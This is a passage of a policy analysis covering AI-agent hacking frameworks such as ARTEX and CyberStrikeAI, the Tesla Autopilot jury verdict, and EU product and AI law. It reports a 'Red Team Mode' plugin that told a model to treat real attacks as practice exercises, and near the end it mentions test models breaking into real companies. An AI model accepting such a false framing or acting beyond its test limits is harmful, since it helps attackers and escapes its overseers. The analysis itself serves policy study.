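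Most of the case details come from companies, as YAC News points out. CrowdStrike, Zscaler and the EU's CERT-EU supplied the South Korean cases, and Microsoft supplied the three-hour figure. These organisations investigated real break-ins, so their evidence is much better than a scan of the internet. But the three-hour figure applies only to "some intrusions", so we don't know how long a typical one took.

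According to the FBI alert, attackers compromised a cloud backup service belonging to ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Hale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, writes that the compromise "enabled access to" those accounts, but the FBI reported only attempted sign-ins. Some people also suspected ARTEX when Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks had outages in the days around the alert. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence of a connection.

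Estimates of how many people run ARTEX come from counting control panels that operators left open to the internet. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that Censys found 1,465 machines with an exposed panel. The FBI, citing Censys, gives more than 1,600 panels in early November and expects the true number of installations to be much higher. These counts don't show how many operators are criminals, since an authorised tester's panel would look the same in a scan. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* adds that at least a tenth of the exposed installations appeared alongside other malicious tools, but the purpose of the rest is unclear.

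Amazon published its own findings on the day of the alert. Greig reports that Amazon had found several groups with links to China using ARTEX, including one that stole the keys companies use to pay for AI models. That group used the stolen keys, at the victims' expense, to run the agents that looked for more keys.

### Copies, a paid edition and a backdoor

The developer's page disappeared from GitHub around 8 October. GitHub shows the same "not found" message whether an owner has deleted a project or made it private, so outsiders can't tell which happened. Copies that other people had already made were unaffected. YAC News describes one with a promise of continued maintenance and another translated into English. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 samples and sorted them into 11 families of modified copies, some renamed and some disguised with harmless-looking page titles.

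ARTEX also has a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO. The FBI and Google both mention it but don't name the seller, and the public record doesn't show whether Autumn-27 is connected to it.

One of the copies contained a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. A Cloud Security Alliance note from 6 November describes this copy, a ready-made ARTEX package on Docker Hub, a public directory of containers. People had downloaded it about 9,000 times, and between 2 and 4 November, 62 installations visible on the internet were running it. The Alliance found no report that anyone had used the backdoor. It could be disastrous for an authorised tester, whose machine often holds passwords and a list of a client's weaknesses. The withdrawal of ARTEX may have made the problem worse for honest users, who no longer had an official source to compare a copy against.

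Several people were still offering ARTEX on GitHub in late November. Cox (2026) interviewed them, and their main defence was that the code is already everywhere. The article, *I'm not going to remove the repository*, takes its title from a flat refusal to take a copy down.

The distributors are probably right that removing one copy would make little difference, since anybody who wanted ARTEX could find it elsewhere within minutes. But every distributor can say this, and the code stays widely available partly because they all do. The defence is also weaker for someone who updates or translates the program than for someone who only stores it. Without updates, an attack tool becomes less useful as its targets change, and a translation opens it to people who couldn't read the original.

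### HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI

HexStrike AI connects language models to more than 150 existing security tools through the Model Context Protocol. It became notorious in September 2025, when the security firm Check Point described posts about it on criminal forums. Posters said they were using it against newly announced flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a widely used product for managing network traffic, and some offered to sell access to vulnerable machines. The posts show that criminals were interested in the tool, but they are weak evidence of successful attacks, because people selling stolen access have an incentive to exaggerate and outsiders could not tell from the posts whether HexStrike had compromised the machines.

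Better evidence came more than a year later. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) lists HexStrike, ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and PentAGI as tools that the agency has observed attackers using. CISA responds to break-ins at American government bodies and infrastructure companies, so it has seen evidence that a forum reader has not. But the guide doesn't connect HexStrike to any specific incident. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were involved.

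In February 2026, Amazon described a campaign in which a Russian-speaking attacker entered more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. These devices control traffic into a company's network. The security firm Team Cymru then found CyberStrikeAI running on a server that the attacker had used. A server can run many programs, and Amazon had reported that the attacker relied on several commercial AI services, so the evidence does not support the headlines that blamed the tool for the whole campaign. Amazon also attributed the break-ins to management pages open to the internet and weak passwords without a second login step, many of which an ordinary script could have found.

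In November 2026 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described attacks on educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. The attackers were already inside a network when they used CyberStrikeAI to go from exploring it to controlling all of it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). This is good evidence that attackers can do serious damage with the tool, though it comes from one campaign.

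### General-purpose agents adapted for attacks

Besides penetration-testing tools, attackers have adapted Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that, like OpenClaw, people mostly use as a general assistant.

Italy's cybersecurity agency has described a similar adaptation of DeepSeek Harness, a program for running agents. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers added a "Red Team Mode" plugin that instructed the model to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises. One agent assigned tasks and checked the results, while five others did the work. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours.

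The plugin deliberately uses a confusion that arose by accident in Anthropic's cyber evaluations, where a false statement about the setting also served as permission. Because the plugin is a small addition to a framework with many legitimate uses, no maker of attack tools could have prevented this by withholding a product. The framework's maker could withdraw it only by taking it away from everyone else who uses it.

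### ThreatBook closes the open version

CyberStrikeAI's GitHub page carried a warning: "Use CyberStrikeAI only on systems you own or are explicitly authorized to test." The tool also recorded each step so that people could supervise and review the agents. This record is useful to a tester who must account for the work to a client, but it only helps a criminal operator supervise the attack.

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI at the end of September 2026. On 26 November ThreatBook announced that it had permanently removed the open version because attackers around the world were using such tools. It said a closed edition with more features would be available to "verified enterprises only". By then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks, or copies, of the project. The Hacker News found independent copies still available four days after the announcement, and ThreatBook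 warned users that such copies might not be safe.

The decision also served ThreatBook's business. ThreatBook's *News Releases* show that it launched RedAgents, the commercial service that now includes CyberStrikeAI, on 16 October, about six weeks before it ended the free version. The danger was already known by then, because researchers had linked the tool to the FortiGate campaign more than six months before the purchase. Even if the motive was commercial, selling only to verified companies is a real control, and a company with revenue can pay staff to check customers. But ThreatBook applied this control to future customers only after the earlier version had spread beyond its reach.

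### Cobalt Strike: screening buyers from the start

Cobalt Strike is an older tool that has always been commercial and has no AI agents of its own. It imitates an intruder already inside a network, so that a company can test whether its security staff would notice. A small program on the compromised computer runs commands from a server that the tester controls. The American company Fortra owns Cobalt Strike and screens buyers before selling them a licence.

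Despite the screening, criminals obtained copies of the tool, removed the licence check and shared the cracked versions. For years these were a standard part of ransomware attacks, in which intruders lock a victim's files and demand payment. Microsoft linked ransomware groups that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

Yet Cobalt Strike's licence gave defenders two advantages that ARTEX's does not. Fortra sends updates only to its customers, so cracked copies tend to be out of date. In 2022 Google's researchers wrote detection rules for older versions, which let companies block most criminal copies without blocking authorised testers using the current version. Defenders can't use version numbers to tell criminals from authorised testers if everybody gets each update at the same time.

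The second advantage is that a cracked copy infringes copyright whatever its user does with it. On 31 March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an association through which healthcare organisations share security information, won an order from a federal court in New York that let them disrupt servers criminals used to run cracked copies. Their case relied partly on copyright, and they did not have to identify every operator or prove each break-in. Autumn-27 could hardly bring such a case over ordinary copies of ARTEX, because the AGPL allows people to make and share them.

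In the last week of June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led police forces from six other countries in Operation Morpheus. They reported 690 internet addresses connected with criminal use to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week. An operator who loses a server can rent another, so the number of takedowns is little evidence of a lasting effect.

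Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike it observed in use had fallen by 80 per cent over two years. It said malicious servers now stayed up for less than a week after discovery in the United States and less than two weeks elsewhere. Fortra sells the tool and benefits from appearing to control it, and criminals may have become better at hiding. Even so, such a large fall during a period of court orders and takedowns is the best evidence in any of these cases that a maker can reduce the misuse of an attack tool after losing control of it.

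Ransomware attacks may not have fallen by the same amount. Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that criminals and state groups were adopting Sliver, a free alternative from Bishop Fox, and some of the missing Cobalt Strike users probably changed tools. They would have had to learn the new program, but that is a much smaller gain for defenders than an 80 per cent fall in attacks.

### Restricted access to AI models

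AI companies have recently begun to control who can use their most capable models for hacking. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some restrictions on hacking requests for security professionals who verify their identity. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before other people had models of similar ability. In September Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders, and OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level on the company's scale of hacking ability, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026).

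A model that runs on its maker's own computers is easier to control than a program on a customer's disk.

| Product | Who can get it from the supplier | What the supplier can do after misuse |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, before October 2026 | Anyone | Remove its own page and stop updates |
| CyberStrikeAI, closed edition | Companies that ThreatBook has verified | Stop serving a customer, but not recall the earlier open version |
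| Cobalt Strike | Buyers that Fortra has screened | Withhold updates and take legal action against unlicensed copies |
| Restricted AI models | Organisations or people the company has approved | Examine requests and end access immediately |

A company that hosts a model can therefore correct a bad decision about a customer, which the maker of a downloaded program usually can't do. Criminals can still get in through a legitimate customer, for example by stealing its AI keys, as Amazon described. A stolen key is equivalent to a cracked copy of a program, except that the company can cancel the key once someone notices the theft.

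Verification also establishes only who a user is, not whose systems they may attack. A verified professional can still attack a company that never agreed to a test. But a named person is easier to hold to account afterwards, and may be deterred by that. The companies that verify users could also ask for evidence of permission for each target, but this would be slow, and their staff would have to judge contracts between strangers.

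The programmes also leave out people with a good use for the models. Large companies and well-known software projects can get through an application process more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small library or a student learning to test. Attackers can also switch to another company's models when one company restricts its own. Most of the attackers' ARTEX installations in the FBI's analysis ran on DeepSeek, so many attackers evidently found a cheap model that complies with their requests good enough.

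### For and against open release

Developers of open attack tools argue that defenders need them. A small company can't afford a team of testers, and an agent that finds an open management page before an attacker does may prevent a break-in. Open code also lets the client's staff see what a tester is about to run on their network. This argument is plausible, and security professionals have relied on free testing tools for decades. But the recent cases provide no measure of the benefit. GitHub stars and exposed control panels don't show whether a tool's users are testers or attackers, and companies rarely announce attacks that a test prevented.

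The developers' other main argument, that attackers would manage without any particular tool, has better evidence behind it. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June, before the release of ARTEX, described a suspected Chinese group using open-source tools and a multi-agent testing framework against Asian technology firms. CISA lists five frameworks, and the Italian attackers adapted a sixth program not on the list. The FBI was still warning about ARTEX five weeks after its developer withdrew it. Withdrawing one tool does little to stop a capable group.

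Whether the argument holds for beginners is less clear. The FBI writes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, and *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers will probably become much more dangerous over the following year. Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint is more cautious. In Otto's article, he describes people on Russian-language forums asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how to run the frameworks. A free download has therefore lowered the barrier without removing it. Gray expects the larger change to come when someone sells the attacks as a hosted service, because buyers would no longer need to run the frameworks themselves.

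Anthropic has argued that the software around a model, which chains the stages of an attack together, will increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers. If so, the maker of a free framework gives low-skilled attackers the part they would find hardest to build. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in attributing the danger to something else. But the attacks that used ARTEX support its argument, since the attackers did serious harm with cheap models.

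Opponents of open release also point to speed and scale. CISA agrees that the tools help attackers reach more organisations faster, but finds that they use the same methods against the same weaknesses. Installing updates and requiring a second login step therefore still help, but scale alone can do a lot of harm. If one organisation in 50 has left open a weakness that an attacker can exploit, a group that tries 100 organisations a month by hand will get into two. If agents let the same group try 5,000 a month, it will get into 100, even though the agents are no more skilled than the people were. These numbers are invented, but the FortiGate campaign had roughly this form, with one attacker looking for easy targets in dozens of countries.

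These cases best support the objection that an openly distributed tool cannot be recalled. Autumn-27 and ThreatBook both concluded that open distribution had been a mistake, or at least could not continue, but they could apply that conclusion only to future versions. Fortra could also act against copies already in circulation, though slowly and with the help of a court and several police forces, because it had never given the public a right to copy its program.

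This is a reason to treat the first release differently from later decisions. A maker who begins with verified users can open the tool to everyone if there turns out to be little misuse, but a public release can't be undone. Restricting the first release burdens honest users who have to wait or can't prove who they are. A maker could reduce that burden by publishing the parts that find weaknesses and restricting those that exploit them automatically, though a list of weaknesses is useful to an attacker too. Delaying public release makes most sense for a tool that would let an unskilled person do what previously took a team, and would achieve very little for one that only repeats what a dozen free programs already do.

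## Tesla Autopilot: a jury weighs the manual against a missing limit

Tesla had to defend a written limit to a jury, whereas Anyscale and OpenClaw's maintainers have defended theirs mainly to security researchers. Tesla's manual restricted the steering function of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to highways and similar roads, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot on a rural road in Florida hit a parked car and killed a woman standing beside it. In August 2025 a jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible.

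### What the manual required and what the car enforced

A driving system's operational design domain is the setting its maker designed it for, including the type of road, the weather and the time of day.

Autopilot combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) classes such systems as Level 2, which means the driver must watch the road and remains responsible while the system steers. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, quotes the manual for the 2019 Model S. Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", and drivers were not to use it on city streets or near pedestrians and cyclists, but the car itself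 enforced different limits.

| Situation | What the 2019 Model S did |
|---|---|
| Seat belt unfastened, door open, headlights off, or speed above 90 mph | Blocked Autopilot |
| A road that was not a highway | Held cruise control to 45 mph unless the driver pressed the accelerator, but allowed Autosteer |
| No hands detected on the wheel | Gave up to three warnings, then switched Autopilot off for the rest of the drive |
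| Driver parked and shifted back into drive | Allowed Autopilot again |

The car had to identify the type of road it was on to apply the 45 mph limit. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims, concluded that Tesla could have used the same information to make Autosteer unavailable on unsuitable roads. Tesla replied that under SAE guidance the driver of a Level 2 car decides where to use the system.

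### Why investigators wanted a limit on roads

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot order a recall. In May 2016, a driver using Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, when a truck crossed the path of his Tesla. The board found that he had relied too much on the automation, and that the system's design had let him use it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. In 2017, it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they had designed them for.

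Tesla responded that it would evaluate the recommendations and keep telling customers that "drivers need to remain attentive at all times" (Fortune, 2017). That instruction is hard to rely on because drivers learn to pay less attention when a system usually works. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, made this point about highly automated systems in general.

In March 2019, another Tesla driver died when the car went under a truck crossing the road in Delray Beach, Florida. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions among the contributing causes. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* quotes Sumwalt as calling it the third fatal crash of this kind the board had investigated. Trucks do not cross limited-access roads, so if Tesla had restricted Autosteer to those roads, it would not have been available at the Williston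 or Delray Beach crash sites.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator responsible for recalls, did not press for the same limit, and Tesla argued in court that NHTSA had rejected the board's recommendation. The agency did investigate whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on. Investigators excluded 377, for example because another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds.

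NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use so freely. The agency's figures establish a pattern of inattention that Tesla's warnings had not prevented. They don't establish that driving with Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it, because Tesla does not learn of every crash and the agency could not calculate a reliable rate.

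### The 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with Autopilot. It acknowledged in its filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and it sent the cars a software update with stronger controls. The update still did not restrict Autosteer to the roads named in the manual.

Four months later NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars, and notes that part of the remedy was not an enforced default, since owners had to opt in and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) adds that testers who covered the camera found no difference in when the driver warnings began. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), nearly 99 per cent of the cars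 had received the update by January 2026. That is far more than a printed warning could reach, but the figure does not show how many drivers pay attention.

### The crash in Key Largo

George McGee drove his Model S on a 100-mile commute between Boca Raton and the Key Largo area. In three months, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he was inattentive. He often pulled over and shifted into park and then back into drive, and he had Autopilot running again after an average of two and a half minutes. Tesla had this history in its records but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

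On 25 April 2019 the driver was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with no central divider, where pedestrians often walked. He pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, and the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. About a minute later he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it had neither braked nor sounded an alarm.

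McGee, who had not read the manual, admitted that he was responsible for driving safely and had not been watching the road. He also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. These statements are compatible because a person can accept responsibility for a job and still expect a backup to catch mistakes.

### The arguments at trial

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that McGee was not a defendant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, says in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the plaintiffs argued the car should have had a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

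Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause, since he had overridden the cruise control and an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. It also said that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in time. The plaintiffs answered that Cadillac's Super Cruise already blocked drivers from using it outside its design domain. Tesla objected that Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed stricter safeguards.

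Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. Moore answered that McGee used Autopilot for at least 84 per cent of his driving time, and that without it on Card Sound Road he would have had to steer and would probably have been more alert. Judge Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to prove causation with certainty and left the question to the jury.

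### Why a clear warning did not settle the case

Florida law treats defective design and inadequate warning as separate product liability claims. Courts use two tests for design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. A plaintiff can win under the consumer-expectation test without proposing an alternative design.

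Because both tests cover foreseeable misuse, a maker can't limit its responsibility simply by stating what the product is for. By 2019, Tesla could hardly call McGee's use unforeseeable. The NTSB had warned Tesla two years earlier, and Tesla's own records showed that McGee repeatedly ignored the car's alerts to pay attention. But Florida law doesn't require makers to build the safest possible product or insure the public against every accident, and courts judge a design by the technology available when the product was made.

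A warning must make the possible harm clear, unless the danger is obvious or the user already knows of it. Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road. Judge Bloom thought the question was instead whether drivers knew the risk of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision. Tesla's publicity had encouraged them to trust Autopilot, and two days before the crash the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

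She also ruled that the messages on the car's screen could not count as adequate warnings as a matter of law, because they gave drivers instructions without mentioning injury or death. The manual mentioned both. A driver who hasn't read a warning normally can't blame its wording, but an expert testified that the manual was hard to find through the touchscreen, so a jury could decide that Tesla was at fault for the driver not reading it.

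The judge wrote that the manual's warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", but she still sent the design claim to trial. Under her ruling, even a good warning would not excuse Tesla if it had left out a reasonable safer design. She pointed out that Tesla did not leave every safety decision to the driver, since the car blocked Autopilot when the seat belt was unfastened. She decided only that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs.

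### The verdict and the appeal

The jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the full verdict as $329 million, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and $129 million in compensation. Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which brings its total with punitive damages to about $243 million.

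The plaintiffs presented several missing features and inadequate warnings together, so it is unclear whether the jury would have held Tesla liable for the missing road limit alone. A different jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides was the first such case with a victim outside the car.

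Tesla asked Judge Bloom to set the verdict aside, but she refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

The Chamber and three other business groups argue that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect a car to restrict where Autopilot worked, and that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features. They also warn that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that don't exist. That is a good objection to the braking claim, but a road limit would not have caused false braking. The drawback of a road limit is that careful drivers would have lost Autosteer on rural roads.

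The punitive damages are more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) calls them baseless because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow, because punitive damages depend on Tesla's own conduct, and a company can be reckless even if someone else is more at fault. But Florida sets a very high standard for carmakers, requiring a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025 a state appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in a similar case, Banner, because Autopilot met industry standards. Judge Bloom found stronger evidence in this case, including the NTSB's warning and Tesla's ability to add the limit.

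The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the compensation means only Tesla's share, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

### How far the case applies to agent software

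The reasoning about foreseeable misuse applies most directly to a maker whose software can already detect that it is outside its intended setting. Tesla's car could identify the road, much as OpenClaw's audit can detect signs that people with different levels of trust share a gateway. Misuse is also harder to call unforeseeable once the maker has evidence of it, as Anyscale had about exposed Ray clusters from March 2024. Florida law also allows injured bystanders to sue over a defective product, which matters because the people harmed by an agent are often not the ones who installed it.

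But Benavides involved a death and a severe injury. The agent failures in the earlier cases mostly caused people to lose data, money or working time, and American product-liability law generally makes purely financial losses much harder to recover. Recovering them usually depends on contracts, in which software companies can limit what they owe.

Tesla also sold the car, wrote its software and manual, and collected records of how McGee drove. Ray, Redis and OpenClaw are free to download, and their makers may know nothing about a particular installation. A court would first have to decide whether free code is a product and its author a manufacturer. Cursor and Anthropic, which sell coding agents, are closer to Tesla's position. A jury could in principle divide fault among a tool's maker, integrator and operator, as the jury did between Tesla and McGee, but the plaintiffs would have to show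 what each contributed.

McGee was careless, but the people who broke into Ray clusters meant to do harm. A maker could argue that their crimes caused the damage rather than its design, though the argument is weaker if such attacks were foreseeable. Tesla's car could detect an unsuitable road, so the case offers the least guidance on attack tools such as ARTEX, which can't detect that permission is missing.

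## European law on intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and secure defaults

Six years after the crash, the Florida jury had to decide whether Tesla should have limited where Autosteer worked. European law settles more of these questions in advance. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models inside them, and the Product Liability Directive determines when a maker must compensate people harmed by its product. National criminal law can also punish people who make or share hacking tools.

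Many of these rules are new or do not apply yet. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed some of them through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The rules for high-risk AI systems will now apply from late 2027 or 2028, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report on the agreed text. The amendment did not change the other two laws discussed in this section, and in July the European Commission still expected the Cyber Resilience Act to apply by the end of 2027.

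| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| AI Act: makers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of attacks | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | To products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure defaults and other design requirements | From 11 December 2027 |
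| AI Act: high-risk systems, including Article 25 | From late 2027 or 2028, depending on the system |

### Secure defaults in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly binds the manufacturer, the person or company that puts a product on the market under its own name. The manufacturer must assess the security risks of the product's intended purpose, which is the use that its instructions, advertising and technical documents describe. The assessment must also cover the conditions of use, such as the network on which the product will run, and reasonably foreseeable use, which includes unintended uses that ordinary human behaviour is likely to lead to.

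The assessment determines how the Act's security requirements apply to the product. According to the text reproduced by the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, products must reach the market "with a secure by default configuration". They must also protect against unauthorised access and give attackers as few openings as possible. The stated exception to the secure default is for tailor-made products, where the manufacturer and a business customer may agree on something else. A program that everyone downloads in the same form is not tailor-made, so a clause in its standard licence would not be enough to waive the requirement.

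A manufacturer might still argue, as Anyscale did about Ray, that its product is meant for closed networks and needs no login. The Act lets a manufacturer omit a requirement that doesn't apply to its product if it justifies the omission in writing, but the justification would have to take account of foreseeable use. After Oligo found exposed Ray clusters in 2024, a manufacturer could hardly have claimed that users were unlikely to put one on the internet. A program that people mostly use on one machine might not need a login, though, if it accepts only local connections, as Ollama does.

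A manufacturer must still provide a manual and tell users about foreseeable misuse that could create a significant security risk. It would therefore still have to give warnings like Anyscale's, but they could not replace the secure default. Authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main requirements.

The reporting duty began earlier than the rest and also covers products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to warn the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used a weakness without the system owner's permission. On a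 natural reading, a manufacturer would have to report such an attack even if it regarded the weakness as intended behaviour, as Anyscale did with Ray's open interface.

### Free software and hosted services

All of this applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain it, list signs of such activity other than charging a price. A maker may count as commercial if it sells support for more than the support costs, uses the program to sell other services, or requires users' personal data for purposes such as advertising. A free project doesn't become commercial just because it has regular releases or receives money or code from companies. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the Act.

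A foundation or company that gives lasting support to a free project intended for commercial use may be an "open-source software steward". Stewards need a written security policy, must cooperate with the authorities, and must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. Authorities cannot fine them, and the Act's requirement of a secure default doesn't apply to them.

It may be hard to tell which rules apply to a particular project. Anyscale sells services built on Ray, which points towards a manufacturer's duties, but Ray now belongs to a foundation, which would normally be a steward. If only a steward's duties applied, nobody would have to ship the free version with a secure default. A company that built Ray into a paid product would still have to give that product a secure default, exercise due diligence over any free component, and report flaws it found to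 the component's maintainers.

Hosted services are largely outside the Act, though it covers a service on the manufacturer's computers if a product needs that service to work, such as the servers behind a phone app. A website used through a browser generally falls under the NIS 2 Directive, an EU law on the security of important organisations. For cloud providers, that directive applies only to medium-sized and larger companies. Many of the failures involving the Model Context Protocol happened on hosted platforms where an integrator had let customers enter a launch command, and a small company could make the same mistake on such a platform without breaking either law.

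### Purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act defines intended purpose in much the same way. Its definition, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), includes "the specific context and conditions of use" given in instructions and promotional material. A maker therefore can't rely on a narrow manual if it advertises broader uses. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

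These definitions matter most for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or mark exams. The makers of these systems, whom the Act calls providers, must assess the risks of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. They must remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add protective measures for what remains, and give users information. Safety engineers apply a similar order of preference to machinery. But an agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run any command on its owner's computer, so this duty would not have covered most of the tools whose assumptions failed in 2025 and 2026. Before August 2026, the European Commission described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

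Article 25 applies when someone other than the original provider changes a system's purpose. If a company sells another provider's general assistant as a way to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider loses that role for the system. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, it must still supply technical documents, access for testing and information about known limitations.

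The maker can avoid even that duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. This rule is reasonable if the other company can test the system itself. If it can't, the maker knows the system's weaknesses but has no duty under Article 25 to reveal them. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from a separate duty to agree in writing what help they will give, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

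Article 25 would rarely apply to the failures in earlier sections, because most of them involved a change of network or users rather than purpose. An assistant that answers ten people in a Slack channel does the same work as one that answers its owner. One could argue that changing the "conditions of use" also changed the purpose, but this would matter only if the change made the system high-risk.

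The July amendment treats intention differently in two places. For safety components, which can make a whole system high-risk, the European Union explains that the provider determines the system's purpose. But a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent also covers systems intended for other purposes, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get round them. If misuse occurs, the corrective measures expected of the provider depend partly on how it released the system, including as open source. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for attack frameworks such as ARTEX, but it would have been harder to apply, because software can sometimes recognise a forbidden image but cannot detect that a user lacks permission.

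### Whether the research exemption covers the escapes

The AI Act's two research exemptions both bear on the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies during tests. Article 2(6), reproduced by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws, excludes systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model before its maker places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemptions exist because the Act should not undermine research, according to Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

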